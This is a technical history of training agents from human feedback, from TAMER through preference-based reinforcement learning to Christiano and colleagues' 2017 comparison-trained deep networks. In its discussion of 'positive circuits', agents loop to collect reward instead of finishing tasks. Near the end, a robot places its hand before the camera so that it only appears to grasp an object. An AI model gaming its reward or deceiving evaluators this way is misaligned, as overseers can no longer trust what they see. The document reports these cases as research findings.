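Cobot and Sophie both treated a person's signals as ordinary reward. In 2009, Knox and Stone proposed that an agent should learn to predict those signals instead. Their framework, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), fits a function to the trainer's feedback by supervised learning and uses the function's predictions to choose actions. RLHF kept the method of fitting a function to human feedback, although its reward models are far larger and learn mostly from comparisons.

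### How TAMER learns

At each time step, the program checks whether the trainer has sent feedback since the previous step. If so, it compares the feedback with its model's prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It then predicts the feedback for every action available in the new state and takes the one with the highest prediction.

In Knox and Stone's Tetris agent, an action is a final resting place for the falling piece, and the model describes each placement by how it changes the board. Suppose, to simplify, that the model considers only the number of holes a placement creates (empty squares trapped under blocks), and predicts w times that number. The weight w starts at zero. The agent creates two holes and the trainer sends −1. The model had predicted 0, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

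w = 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2

The model now predicts −0.2 for any placement that creates one hole and −0.4 for any that creates two, even on boards the trainer has never seen. Sophie's algorithm kept a separate estimate for every action in every state, so a single reward changed only one of them.

Knox and Stone point out that the agent will choose the right actions as long as the model ranks the actions in each state correctly, so the predictions don't have to match the trainer's numbers. A trainer who is equally generous to every action leaves that ranking unchanged. TAMER therefore gets some of the protection against bias that comparisons offer, while still using scalar reward.

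The protection doesn't extend to actions the agent hasn't tried. TAMER normally takes the action with the highest predicted reward and never experiments at random. It relies on the trainer to punish a poor action until its predicted reward falls below an alternative's. If a kind trainer gives a mediocre placement a small positive reward, the agent may keep making placements like it. The surplus of praise seen in Sophie's Kitchen could therefore hold a TAMER agent back.

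When the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER doesn't update its model. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped because the agent is already good enough. This keeps silence from satisfied users, like Cobot's, from lowering the algorithm's estimate of an action they like. But it also means that a trainer can't express mild disapproval by withholding praise. In Knox and Stone's 2014 study, however, the agents that people trained in a small grid world updated their models at every step, with or without feedback.

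### Which action the trainer meant

Tetris pieces landed less than once per second, so trainers could respond to each placement before the next, and the program credited their feedback to the latest placement. Knox and Stone's other task was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. The car takes a new action about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for trainers to respond to each action before the next.

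They solved this by spreading the credit for each signal over recent actions. They assumed a distribution of response times, drawing on the psychologist William Hockley's 1984 measurements of how quickly people search a display and press a button. Each action's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, which is the area under that distribution for the period when the action was under way.

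For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If an action has just ended when the trainer presses the key, the shares are:

| When the action took place | Share of credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the key press | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 0.375 |

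The algorithm blends the descriptions of these actions in the same proportions, compares the model's prediction for the blend with the trainer's signal, and corrects the model. Most of the credit therefore goes to the neighbours of the action the trainer meant. This does little harm while the car keeps accelerating in one direction, because the neighbouring actions are much the same. It matters more just after the car changes direction, when some of the praise for the change goes to the actions before it. Averaged over many signals, the actions the trainer likes should still receive the most credit, but the trainer has to send more signals because the credit is spread across several actions.

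The method also assumes that people respond only to what has already happened, so its distribution of delays gives no credit to future actions. However, Sophie's players often rewarded what they hoped Sophie would do next. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) expected trainers to do this with other agents too, but saw no obvious way to divide credit between past and future actions.

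### Why TAMER considers only the next signal

TAMER's discount factor is zero mainly because a trainer who says "good" has already taken later consequences into account. *Design Principles* gives the example of a person teaching checkers, who may criticise a move that will lead to trouble even if it loses no pieces. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the central theoretical contribution of research on interactive shaping is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

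The other reason is that an agent that adds up human rewards can collect reward by going in loops instead of finishing its task, as Ho and colleagues' virtual dogs did. Knox and Stone call a loop that earns more reward than punishment a "positive circuit".

In their 2014 study, Knox and Stone used feedback from 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents. They trained new agents on the reward model fitted to each person's feedback, using various discount factors. The new agents performed best when the discount factor was low. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and with a discount factor of 1, all 19 did.

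Those 19 people had trained an agent that considered only immediate reward, and might have given different feedback to one that looked further ahead. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 others train agents in the grid world, each of which used one of five discount factors from the start. Performance again fell as the discount factor rose. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit. Even among trainers who had given more punishment than reward, half had models with a positive circuit. So giving more reward than punishment makes these circuits more likely, but correcting that imbalance wouldn't reliably remove them.

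Ignoring future reward avoids the circuits but makes more work for the trainer, who can't simply reward the agent for reaching the goal and let it work out the route. The trainer has to teach it what to do at each point along the way, which Knox and Stone call micromanaging.

Knox and Stone found a remedy for small tasks. When the agent reached the goal, they moved it back to the start and let it keep crediting later rewards to its earlier actions. Reaching the goal then no longer ended the agent's rewards, and agents with a discount factor of 0.99 learned well. These agents had also learned something about where the goal was. Knox and Stone placed the 19 that had learned the task in ten positions off the best route, and 18 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another. No agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

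The grid had only 30 squares, so the program could recalculate the value of every square many times per second. In a larger task, it would have to recalculate mainly the squares near the agent. When Knox and Stone imposed that restriction, agents took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, instead of 70. They suspect that squares near the agent accumulated positive value while distant ones stayed at zero, so the agent tended to stay where it had already been.

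### Quick to learn, quick to stop

For the original Tetris experiment, Knox and Stone recruited nine people and told them nothing about how the agent learned. Each trained an agent from scratch three times, and only the third attempt counted. By the third game of that attempt, the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for algorithms that learned from the game's own score:

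| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best lines per game | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy search (cross-entropy method) | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Policy search (genetic algorithm) | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

Policy-search algorithms try out many complete policies and keep the ones that score best. They play many games before making their first change, so the comparison at game 3 slightly overstates TAMER's advantage. Still, TAMER does learn quickly. An untrained agent almost never completes a line in Tetris, so it can learn little from the score, but a person can praise a tidy placement immediately.

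Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better. From then on, most of the agents played by a fixed policy, and their scores varied only with the random sequence of pieces. One agent, for example, cleared 809 lines in its ninth game without having learned anything new.

The trainers may have been right that they could do no more with that agent, but the limit was probably due in part to its model. A trainer can't teach a distinction that the model can't represent, however long the trainer watches. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) used a version of the Tetris agent whose model described the board in more detail. With the ordinary training interface, the agents ended up clearing an average of 926.5 lines per game, about 14 times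 as many as in 2009. Their trainers also had up to a week, so the richer model can't account for all of the improvement.

Even 926 lines is a tiny fraction of what policy search achieved. Part of the reason may be that a person judging single placements cannot tell a policy that will clear 100,000 lines from one that will clear 300,000, while scores from enough games can show the difference.

The results for Mountain Car were similar but less dramatic. Nineteen people trained agents, and Knox and Stone compared these with a standard algorithm that learned from the time taken to reach the goal. When they tuned the standard algorithm for performance over 20 attempts, it did worse than the TAMER agents for the first five and about as well afterwards. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat it, and agents with the five worst did somewhat worse. Knox and Stone concluded that human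 feedback is better for learning quickly and programmed reward for the best final performance, and suggested starting with human feedback and fine-tuning with programmed reward.

### Teachers and critics

An obvious remedy for trainers stopping too early is to keep them interested. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues first tested whether it matters that people know they are teaching. They told 27 students that a Tetris agent would learn from their feedback, and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording, although the second group's feedback also trained an agent.

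Over 720 placements, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. A further analysis found that the data were more than four times as likely if the role made no difference as they were under the range of differences the researchers considered. Most of the researchers had expected the teachers to ease off once the agent was playing reasonably well, which might have left it worse trained. Another possibility was that teachers would be more attentive and do better.

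The result is some evidence against the idea that Cobot's users stopped responding because they were satisfied. If people give less feedback once the agent is good enough, those who thought they were watching a recording should have given more than the teachers, but they didn't. However, the instructions asked people to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move, so even satisfied teachers had little room to respond less. Feedback was so frequent that the researchers changed the wording for their next experiment, asking people to respond when they felt it was "necessary".

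The experiment is also mildly reassuring about the later practice of judging recordings, because thinking of themselves as critics doesn't seem to make people give worse feedback. It can't show whether recordings work better than live training, since both groups watched play at the same pace and pressed the same keys.

### Misbehaving to get attention

In their second experiment, Knox and colleagues had the agent play worse whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. They hoped the trainer would then give more feedback and the agent would learn more from it. They assigned 30 people to train this agent. Another 30 trained agents that misbehaved just as much, but in response to someone else's feedback, to separate the effect of bad play from the effect of linking it to the trainer's own feedback. The remaining 19 trained an ordinary TAMER agent, which always chose the action it predicted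 was best.

Misbehaviour did not significantly increase feedback across all the trainers, and the ordinary agents learned significantly better than either of the other two kinds. Every agent played as well as it could during the test, so the difference was not due to the others still misbehaving.

The researchers then looked only at successful trainers, reasoning that deliberate bad play is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly anyway. Agents that responded to their own trainer's inattention received more feedback than ordinary agents, but the difference was only marginally significant. The paper presents misbehaviour as a way to increase feedback, but this evidence is weak because it comes from 10 trainers of the responsive agents and 16 of the ordinary ones, chosen after the fact by how well their agents had done.

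Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons why misbehaving agents learned less. Their trainers may have become frustrated and given worse feedback. Or, because the agents made terrible placements, the feedback may have taught them to tell terrible from mediocre when they needed to tell good from best. To test which explanation was right, the researchers proposed keeping the placements but replacing the trainers' feedback with a fixed scoring rule. If the agents still learned less, the placements would be the cause.

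An agent's performance depended heavily on its trainer, and when each agent had only one, a poor trainer could leave it useless. In a test late in training, 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one line per game, 47 cleared more than 100, and only nine fell in between.

### Showing trainers a graph

Li and colleagues changed what the trainer saw rather than how the agent played. They recruited people online to train a Tetris agent as often as they liked over seven days, and analysed the results of 51 of them. Sixteen used the ordinary interface. Another 16 also saw a bar graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The other 19 saw a graph of how uncertain the agent was about each placement, which the researchers hoped would direct feedback to where it was most needed.

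| Interface | People | Feedback compared with ordinary interface | Final lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | – | 926.5 |
| Graph of performance | 16 | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Graph of uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 645.1 |

Both graphs significantly increased the amount of feedback. Average performance rose only with the performance graph, and the group that gave the most feedback trained the worst agents on average, but neither group's performance differed significantly from that of the group using the ordinary interface. The study is good evidence that people give more feedback when the interface encourages it, but only suggestive evidence about how this affects the agent's performance.

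Li and colleagues think that people worked to improve whichever number they could see. The program counted the agent as uncertain about a board if it was unlike the boards that had already received feedback, so any key press lowered the displayed uncertainty, whether or not the judgment was right. Consistent with this, people who saw the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a much wider range of boards, including many with blocks piled up in the middle, where the researchers thought feedback was unlikely to help the agent. Within that group, people who gave more focused feedback had better agents.

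*A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) found the same pattern with many more trainers. In the study, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, trained a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. Some could see how their agent ranked against those of the family or friends they had come with. Trainers in these competitive groups gave slightly more feedback. Their agents also scored higher, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

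### The cost of watching every step

Better motivation could not have closed the gap with policy search, because the games would have become too long for a trainer to watch. A Tetris board is ten squares wide and each piece fills four, so clearing a line takes an average of 2.5 pieces. At roughly one piece per second, a game of 66 lines lasts less than three minutes, a game of 926 lines lasts about 39 minutes, and a game of 348,895 lines lasts about ten days.

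An agent therefore takes more of the trainer's time as it improves. Its games become longer and serious mistakes become rarer, so the trainer has to watch more competent play to find something worth correcting. In Li and colleagues' experiment, everyone with the ordinary interface had stopped within 2,800 placements, only slightly more than the length of one game at the level their agents eventually reached.

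A TAMER agent can keep playing after the trainer leaves, but it stops improving because its model of the trainer changes only when feedback arrives. Further practice without feedback wouldn't help, since with a discount factor of zero the model's predictions already determine the best action in every state.

Unwatched practice becomes useful when the agent treats its predictions of the trainer's feedback as rewards and learns to maximise their sum over time. It can then discover sequences of actions that no trainer demonstrated or judged. The grid-world agents with high discount factors did this on a small scale when they found a way round the obstacle. Christiano and colleagues later used the same approach with deep networks. They note that TAMER also learned a reward function, but in much simpler settings where an agent could learn the desired policy relatively quickly.

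Recording the agent's behaviour also saves attention, because an engineer can choose which moments to show and skip long stretches of routine play. Neither saving requires the trainer to give comparisons instead of scores.

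## Learning from comparisons before deep networks, 2011 to 2014

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, at Université Paris-Sud, brought comparisons into reinforcement learning because they wanted to train swarms of small, cheap robots, not because they wanted to repair TAMER. An engineer may know what a swarm should achieve without knowing how each robot should behave, just as knowing what an ant colony does wouldn't tell you how to design an ant. The engineer then can't write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate the right behaviour, but can watch two attempts and judge which was better.

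Their first paper on the idea, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), drew on learning to rank, a branch of machine learning that search engines use to order their results. The paper is an early example of preference-based reinforcement learning, in which comparisons replace numerical rewards. The researchers did not cite the work on Cobot, Sophie's Kitchen or TAMER in this paper or in two sequels. They argued that judging is less demanding than demonstrating, but did not argue that people are bad at giving scores.

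### Fitting a score to preferences

In the 2011 method, the robot attempts the task and a person ranks the attempt against earlier ones. An algorithm fits a scoring function to the rankings. The robot then tries new policies by itself, scores them with this function, and shows the person a promising one.

The function describes an attempt by how the robot spent its time. A program groups similar sensor and motor readings together and records the share of time the robot spent in each group. The score is a weighted sum of these shares, and the algorithm looks for weights that put each preferred attempt ahead by a fixed margin. As a simplified example, suppose there are only three groups of readings, which correspond to three kinds of place:

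| Share of time | Near a wall | On open floor | Near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Attempt B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B minus A | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

If the person prefers B, the algorithm gives the groups weights of −3, 1 and 2, in proportion to the differences between B's shares and A's. A then scores −1.8 and B scores −0.4. A new attempt with shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 would score 0.6, so the robot can identify it as promising before anyone has seen it. The function is a simple reward model, in which each weight is the reward for time spent in that group.

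Akrour and colleagues tested the method in a simulator, with a program standing in for the person. In a maze, the program picked attempts that got closer to the target or reached it sooner. The robot needed 39 demonstrations on average to reach the target, compared with 140 when an optimiser used the preferences directly, without a scoring function. The scoring function reduced the number of demonstrations because the robot used it to try and score about 70 policies on its own before each one. In a task where two robots had to explore together, the scoring function made learning about ten times faster.

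Preferences didn't help in a 4×4 grid, where the method took about 30 demonstrations to find an optimal policy and a robot that ignored preferences and tried whatever was new took 20. The maze result also supports fitting a model to human feedback rather than using comparisons in particular, since the robot received preferences with or without the scoring function.

### Choosing what to show

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the person's job to saying whether each new attempt was better than the best so far. It also chose more carefully which attempt to show. Many sets of weights still fit the person's first few answers, and they give different estimates of how good an untried policy would be.

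Suppose the best attempt so far scores 5 under all of these sets. One candidate scores 5.5 under all of them, and another scores 2 under half and 9 under the other half. Both candidates average 5.5. But the person will keep the better attempt, so showing the second candidate leaves the robot with a 5 under half the sets and a 9 under the rest. That averages 7, compared with 5.5 for the first candidate, so APRIL would show the second. The researchers adapted this rule from work on recommender systems.

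On both Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment, APRIL took about 15 comparisons to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstration. The preferences again came from a program that never made a mistake.

### Allowing for mistakes

*Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) added a model of human error. It assumes that people make mistakes only when two attempts are close in value. Write z for the true difference in value and δ for the threshold below which mistakes are possible. When z lies between −δ and δ, the probability that the person prefers the first attempt is

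P = 1/2 + z/(2δ)

If the two attempts are equally good, the person picks each half the time. If the first is better by half the threshold, the person picks it 75% of the time, and beyond the threshold the person always picks the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, there is always some chance that the person picks the worse attempt, however large the difference.

The threshold is unknown, so the robot allows it to vary between answers, up to a fixed maximum. With a single fixed threshold, one glaring mistake could stop the robot from working out preferences that were otherwise consistent. Akrour and colleagues add that a varying threshold suits people whose preferences change. However, the robot weights old and new answers equally, so it can tolerate changes in preferences but doesn't adapt to them.

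The researchers then trained a real robot themselves to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. They signaled "better" or "worse" by activating sensors on the learning robot's front or back. In all five runs, five comparisons were enough for the robot to find a policy that reached the goal. In one run, the researcher judging the attempts mistakenly preferred one that spent much less time at the goal. The robot began to assign value to having nothing in sight, but recovered after the next comparison. This evidence is encouraging but very limited, because the researchers knew exactly how the robot learned.

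A simulation showed that the robot's assumptions about a person's reliability can affect how many mistakes the person makes. When the robot underestimated the simulated judge's reliability, it learned more slowly, so it kept showing poor attempts that were hard to tell apart, and the judge made more mistakes. The researchers think the start of training is the most delicate stage for a similar reason, since most early attempts are bad.

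### When the numbers are arbitrary

In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) avoided numerical rewards for a different reason. In many tasks, people can rank outcomes but have no good way to say how far apart they are. In football, for example, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal.

Their most striking example is a chemotherapy simulation in which Zhao and colleagues had earlier set the reward for a patient's death at −60. That reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, and Zhao and colleagues had themselves noticed that these strongly influenced the results.

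The simulated patient receives one of four doses each month for six months. Higher doses shrink the tumour but raise toxicity, and the risk of death rises with both tumour size and toxicity. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the scores with an ordering. A treatment that the patient survives is better than one under which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it does at least as well on both final tumour size and peak toxicity, and better on at least one of them. Two treatments are incomparable if each does better on one measure or if the patient dies under both.

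As with TAMER, the agent only has to rank the actions in each state correctly. For each pair of doses, the algorithm simulated ten pairs of treatments and counted how often each dose led to the better treatment. When one dose did so significantly more often, the result became a training example for a model that ranks the doses in each state. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than any constant dose or a random choice of doses, and the differences were statistically significant.

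However, the ordering could not settle the trade-off between tumour size and toxicity. None of the six policies beat any other on the averages of those two measures taken together, so the learned policy did not beat even random dosing.

Uncertain outcomes cause a deeper problem. Suppose treatment X cures 90% of patients and kills 10%, while treatment Y leaves every patient alive with lasting side effects. Everyone may agree that a cure is better than side effects, and that side effects are better than death, but still disagree about which treatment to choose. If a cure is worth 10, side effects 5 and death −60, X averages 3 and Y is better. If death is worth −20 instead, X averages 7 and is better. The number for death may be arbitrary, but it determines how much risk of death is acceptable in return for a cure.

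The formal framework that Fürnkranz and colleagues propose would rank neither treatment above the other, because X offers the better chance of a cure and Y the better chance of survival. But their algorithm counts wins, and X would beat Y in nine out of ten pairs on average, so the algorithm would tend to favour X however bad death is. Whitfill and Slocum's objection to preference frequencies applies here too, since the number of wins doesn't measure how much better each winning outcome is.

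APRIL's version of the cancer task made any two treatments comparable by adding tumour size to toxicity and preferring the smaller total. That makes one unit of toxicity exactly as bad as one unit of tumour size, which is as arbitrary as −60. A doctor comparing two treatments would also have to weigh toxicity against tumour size, but without having to put a number on the trade-off. A reward model fitted to enough of the doctor's answers would still contain a number for how much toxicity counts relative to tumour size.

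### Short segments instead of whole attempts

Akrour and colleagues' method asked people to judge whole attempts. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) thought that short segments would be easier to assess. They showed the judge two segments that began in the same state and asked which was more like the desired behaviour. Each segment lasted ten steps in Mountain Car and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in a task where the agent had to balance a bicycle for 30,000 steps.

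Wilson and colleagues learned a policy directly from comparisons, without fitting a reward model. Their algorithm samples policies that are consistent with the answers so far, and eventually picks the most probable one. It also uses the sample to choose questions. One method takes two policies from the sample, runs both from the same state, and requests a comparison if they behave very differently. A slower method estimates how much the answer to each of several questions would change the probabilities assigned to the policies, and picks the question with the largest estimated change.

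The algorithm learned all four tasks they tried. In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by the slower method did as well as more than 500 chosen at random. Random questions often showed two almost identical segments, so the answers taught the algorithm little. But careful selection made little difference in Acrobot, where a two-link robot has to swing up into a handstand, because 25 random questions were enough.

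All the answers came from a program that compared both segments with a good policy and chose the closer one, with some errors when the two were similar. The experiment therefore can't show whether people find short segments easier to judge. In Mountain Car, they might not. When the car backs away from the goal to build up speed, a program with access to the whole policy can count this as progress, but a person who sees only ten steps might prefer the car heading towards the goal.

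### Ratings that allow for noise

Scores were still a serious option in 2014, when Daniel, Viering and colleagues published *Active Reward Learning*. They accepted that people are better at relative judgments than absolute ones, but pointed out that a comparison yields only one bit and can't express a strong preference. They cited a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller, who concluded that a person judging something that varies in one respect can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, enough to tell apart roughly 3 to 15 levels.

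Daniel and colleagues knew from earlier work, including Thomaz and Breazeal's, that people's ratings are noisy. Their reward model therefore estimates both the noise in the ratings and its own uncertainty about each attempt. The robot requests a rating only when that uncertainty is more than a chosen multiple of the noise. If the noise is about 50 points and the multiple is 3, for example, the uncertainty must exceed 150 points.

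They used this method to teach a robot hand to pick up a heavy cardboard box without tipping it. In each of three trials the robot made 150 attempts, and a person rated some of them between −1,000 and 1,000. The robot learned a good grasp every time, after 6, 12 and 27 ratings. It needed the most in the third trial because a thumb joint failed partway through and it had to find a new grip. It then used the reward model from the first trial to learn to pick up a pestle, without further ratings. With a simple hand-written reward based on the same force readings, it learned to lift the box but not to keep it level.

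These numbers are similar to the 5 to 39 judgments that Akrour and colleagues' robots needed, but the tasks are too different to show which kind of feedback is more efficient, and Daniel and colleagues did not test ratings against comparisons. Their noise model assumes that errors average out to zero. If the rater became stricter, the later ratings would all be too low by the earlier standard, although a rater who gives only six ratings has little time to change standards. The group used ratings again in its next paper on the method, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015).

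### What stood in the way of larger tasks

Most of these methods depended on people to choose the algorithm's inputs in advance. The camera on Akrour and colleagues' real robot produced 2,028-pixel images, which the researchers reduced by hand to 16 states, based mainly on the distance and direction of the other robot's lights. Daniel and colleagues gave their reward model only the forces at the fingertips. Wilson and colleagues' policies had between 12 and 100 adjustable numbers and took quantities such as angles and speeds as input.

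The 2011 method grouped sensor readings to avoid this work, but it scaled badly. Halving the width of each group can double the number of groups for every dimension in which the readings vary independently. Ten such dimensions could produce 1,024 times as many groups, each needing its own weight. The share of time spent in each group also leaves out the order of events, so a robot that reaches the target and then leaves can get the same score as one that arrives late and stays.

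Akrour and colleagues also tried fitting the scoring function to score policies directly from the 121 numbers that defined the small neural network controlling the robot. The robot learned very little this way. A small change to one of those numbers can completely change what the robot does, so policies with similar numbers may need different scores.

Judging whole attempts was also slow. An attempt at Mountain Car in the APRIL experiment could last 1,000 steps, which would take two and a half minutes at the speed of Knox and Stone's version. Watching 15 such attempts would take more than half an hour. Akrour and colleagues recognised in 2011 that the judge might be reacting to only a fragment of an attempt, and suggested identifying that fragment.

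Wilson and colleagues' short segments reduce both problems, but their method needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state. The bicycle would fall over from most starting positions whatever the agent did, so the researchers used only positions close to upright.

Deep networks can learn useful features from raw images, and Christiano and colleagues later combined them with short clips. But deep networks have far more weights to fit, and Akrour and colleagues designed their method to work with a few dozen to a couple of hundred judgments.

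## The 2017 experiment that trained deep networks from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues, working mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained deep networks on comparisons of short clips. They tried the method on eight simulated robots and on seven Atari video games, where the networks' only input was the screen.

All of these tasks come with a programmed reward. The researchers hid it from the agent during training and used it afterwards to measure how well the agent had done. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens so the reward model couldn't use it. They changed the robots' rewards by removing a penalty for using large turning forces at the joints, because a person watching a video can't see those forces.

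### How the method works

The method uses two kinds of network, a policy and a reward model, and runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, a program cuts pairs of clips from recordings of the agent and sends them to a labeler. In the third, a supervised learning algorithm refits the reward model to the labeler's answers as they arrive. None of these processes waits for the others, so the agent keeps practising while the labeler compares clips.

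Each clip lasts between one and two seconds. The labeler can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The algorithm treats a tie as half a vote for each clip and throws away the "can't tell" answers. Wilson and colleagues had started both segments in the same state, but Christiano and colleagues note that their own clips almost never began that way. A labeler might therefore have to compare a robot in mid-stride with one that has already fallen over.

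To fit the reward model, the algorithm adds up the predicted rewards for the steps in each clip and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. If clip 1's total is higher by 1, the formula gives it a 73% chance of being chosen. If the labeler chooses clip 2 instead, the penalty is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the algorithm lowers its predictions for the steps in clip 1 and raises them for the steps in clip 2. The labeler doesn't indicate which moment decided the choice, so the choice counts equally for or against every step in a clip. The model can learn which steps matter only if they appear in many different clips. TAMER relied on similar averaging to work out which action a trainer had meant.

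The plain formula treats a mistake about an obvious pair as almost impossible. If clip 1's predicted reward is 10 higher and the labeler presses the wrong key, the penalty is about 10, and a few such mistakes could distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, however easy the comparison. The predicted chance of a wrong answer then never falls below 5%, so the penalty never exceeds 3. Akrour and colleagues had assumed, by contrast, that people don't make mistakes once the difference is large enough.

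The researchers usually trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their predictions after putting them on a common scale. To choose questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept the ones on which the three models' predictions differed most. A pair is worth asking about if the models give clip 1 a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, but the answer will probably add little if all three give it 90%. The researchers call this method a crude approximation to estimating how much each answer would help, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

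### What the agents learned

The researchers compared training on human answers, on the true reward, and on answers from a simulated labeler, a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. In all eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to the results of training on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the simulated labeler's to equally useful, depending on the task.

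The results from human feedback are less reliable because each comes from a single training run, while the results from simulated feedback are averages of five. One of the researchers also gave the feedback for two of the eight robots. The other labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

A four-legged robot called Ant learned better from people than from the simulated labeler. The instructions told labelers to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which helped it learn to move. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post about the experiment, says that people sometimes shape the reward better than whoever wrote the original one. With Ant, though, the researchers who wrote the instructions supplied the useful hint.

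With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which would make the task easier to learn. They add that small differences in the scale of the rewards, or in how much the algorithm encouraged random exploration, could also explain the result.

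The Atari games were harder. Labelers made 5,500 comparisons per game, which were often about as useful as 3,300 from the simulated labeler. With simulated answers, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It eventually neared that performance on Seaquest and Qbert, but more slowly, and never reached it on Space Invaders or Breakout. With human answers, it failed to get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat the standard algorithm trained on the true reward. The standard algorithm has little to learn from because it rarely passes a car by chance, while labelers tended to reward any progress towards passing one.

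The researchers also taught three behaviours that had no programmed reward. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. DeepMind's announcement (2017) gives the backflip as an example of what 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert can achieve, but in the paper the researchers made the 900 comparisons themselves.

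People cannot always recognise good behaviour, either. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A labeler comparing that clip with a real but clumsy attempt could easily prefer it, and a labeler giving scores could make the same mistake.

### Where the saving in human time came from

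An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps. At 15 steps per second, watching all of it live would take a person about 926 hours, more than five months of full-time work. The 5,500 comparisons used 11,000 clips of 25 steps each, for a total of 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the agent's experience.

Labelers took 3 to 5 seconds over an average comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons take about 5 hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Comparisons account for very little of the saving, as we can see by working out what it would have cost to score the same clips one at a time. To be pessimistic, suppose that scoring one clip takes as long as comparing two:

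| What the person does | Hours | Cost at the same wage |
|---|---|---|
| Watches every step live | 926 | about $6,700 |
| Scores 11,000 clips one at a time (hypothetical) | 11 | about $80 |
| Compares 5,500 pairs of clips | 5.5 | about $40 |

Scoring would have cut the time by almost 99%. The table doesn't show how much the agent would have learned from the scores, but noisy scores would have to be extremely uninformative to cancel out that saving.

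Most of the saving comes from the reward model, which supplied a reward for every step the labelers never saw. Christiano and colleagues also attribute the saving to learning this separate model. Recording helped because the labelers' five hours could cover moments from all 926 hours, including those the program estimated to be most informative.

Using short clips also reduced the human time each comparison took. The 2017 experiments needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues' work, in which people compared whole attempts, but less than ten times as much human time.

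Labour was estimated at $36 and computing at $25, so the researchers thought there was already little to gain from needing fewer answers. But a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), found that starting from human demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for the same performance. The labour estimate assumes the minimum wage for judgments that take a few seconds, so it wouldn't apply to work that only an expert can judge.

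### The case for comparing instead of scoring

The researchers chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently, especially on the robots and the new behaviours such as the backflip. They report no measurement of this, and they don't say how many people tried scoring, what scale they used, or how much the scores varied. The claim may well be true, and it fits the argument about drifting standards, but the only evidence for it is the impression of people who had tried both.

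The labelers also had instructions that helped them be consistent. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if the two were roughly equal, the one in which it was higher. Anyone following such a rule should give fairly consistent comparisons, and might give fairly consistent scores too. Comparing did not remove all disagreement, and the researchers list inconsistency between contractors working on the same run as one possible reason why human answers did worse than simulated ones on Atari.

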